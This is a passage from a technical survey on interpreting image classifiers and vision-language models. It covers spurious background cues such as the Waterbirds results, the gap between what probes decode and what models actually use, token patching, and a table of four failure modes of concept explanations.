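This complicates automatic searches for spurious cues. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses boxes and outlines to mark where the relevant features should be, but an influential token outside the marked region may represent the background or hold information about the object. The paper states that its scores have not been checked against known spurious correlations.

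### The right class name for the wrong reason

A decoding can also name the object correctly even when the surroundings determine the classifier's answer. *UNBOX* (2026) searches for descriptions that raise the probability of a class, using only the classifier's outputs. For "daisy", the search found descriptions of background vegetation instead of the flower. For "space bar", it found descriptions of typing scenes, whether or not the key was visible. The logit lens would return only "daisy" and "space bar".

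These searches show what is enough to raise a score, but not whether the vegetation decided the label of any particular daisy photograph. Testing that requires separating the object from its surroundings, as *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) did with 1,000 Waterbirds images and a classifier that works with image segments. The table gives accuracy for the four combinations of bird and background, assuming the groups are in the dataset's usual order.

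| Input | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97.6% | 98.2% | 70.5% | 77.0% |
| Bird only | 88.7% | 89.3% | 78.1% | 84.1% |
| Background only | 90.6% | 97.3% | 30.3% | 34.5% |

When the bird and background match, the model classifies correctly slightly more often from the background alone than from the bird alone. A decoding that returns "waterbird" for a waterbird on water is correct but doesn't show whether the model used the bird or the background. When the two conflict, removing the background improves accuracy, so the background caused some of the errors. The bird and background are not perfectly separated, because the classifier's own segments define the bird, and filling that area with a uniform colour can leave its outline visible.

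If bird type and background always match in training, the labels can't distinguish them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) creates this situation for classifiers built on DINOv2's CLS token. A probe for "waterbird" and a probe for "water" would then have identical training labels, so they would differ only in name. Finding out which name fits requires images in which bird type and background don't match.

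How much a model relies on a cue also depends on its training data. In the ResNet-18 models of *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), predictions depended mainly on the object when a background or colour cue was weakly correlated with the label, and mainly on the cue when the correlation was strong. An explanation that is faithful for one model can therefore be wrong for another with the same architecture and classes.

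*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses this dependence to test explanations. It adds a shortcut at 11 rates from 0% to 100% and checks whether the importance assigned to real concepts falls as the classifier relies more on the shortcut. For the paper's own method, importance closely followed the classifier's reliance, with correlations of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes. A method that rated the object as important at every rate would fail. The test averages over many images, so passing it doesn't validate the explanation of a single prediction.

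### Encoded but unused in other architectures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, show similar gaps between what is decoded and what determines the output. They have a different architecture and don't classify from a CLS token, so their figures can't be applied to image classifiers.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models with questions about the colour, material and shape of objects. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers used a probe to check whether its visual tokens still contained evidence for the right answer. By this estimate, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

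Probes make mistakes too, so the researchers made the objects harder to see and measured how often the probe then found nothing. Under an assumption about how the probe responds to such changes, this gave lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. "Unused" here means only that the answer was wrong despite the evidence. But an intervention provides some support, since increasing attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not.

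*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) shows that the measured effect of patching a layer depends heavily on which tokens are patched. In language models, researchers usually patch the last token. In vision-language models, doing so left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged, while patching the image tokens reproduced most of the effect of patching the whole sequence. Patching only the last token would have made the layer seem to have almost no influence.

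A probe can also combine information that a model uses with information that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to split a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into entries. Removing entries that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of entries that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The same method could be applied to a probe on a classifier's CLS token.

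### Four kinds of failure and how to tell them apart

The cases fall into four kinds. Each has a typical sign, but some of the signs look alike until a further test separates them.

| Failure | Sign | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Present but unused | A probe finds the concept, but editing it changes the logit no more than control edits do | Edit the concept in all tokens at that layer; the logit still changes no more than with controls |
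| Used but not decodable | Copying a token changes the answer, but a probe recovers little from it | Try a stronger probe, more images or several tokens together, and edit whatever the new probe finds |
| Moved to another token | Editing the concept's patches works at early layers and fails at later ones | At the later layer, replace the CLS token or other patches too; the effect returns |
| Wrongly named | Editing the decoded direction changes the logit, but the direction also responds to images without the named concept | Use images that vary the concept and its usual companions separately |

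It is easy to mistake a concept whose information has moved to another token for one the model doesn't use. If a researcher edits the reeds out of the patch tokens after layer 9 and the "heron" logit stays the same, the model may not use reeds, or the CLS token may already hold the information about them. Repeating the edit at an earlier layer is a simple first check. If the logit falls there, the model uses something in those patches, and the next step is to edit the CLS token and the patches together at layer 9. If the logit doesn't change at any layer, it is more likely that the model doesn't use reeds, although other components could still be compensating.

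The counting model's CLS token shows why a claim that information is unused should specify the layer. In the middle layers, the token's count didn't change the answer, but later additions to the token may have outweighed it. Measuring the logit while blocking those additions would distinguish a count that has no effect from one that has a weak effect.

When a model seems to use a concept that a probe can't decode, the researcher may have misidentified the concept. For example, if a token changes the "heron" logit but a probe for reeds fails on it, the token may represent water. A probe for water would then succeed, but a stronger probe for reeds wouldn't help.

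An explanation can also fail in two ways at once. When Akash and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, the map for "cold blooded" highlighted surrounding rock, so the concept was misnamed. Their deletion test also did not work because it left the CLS token intact, and fixing one problem would not have fixed the other.
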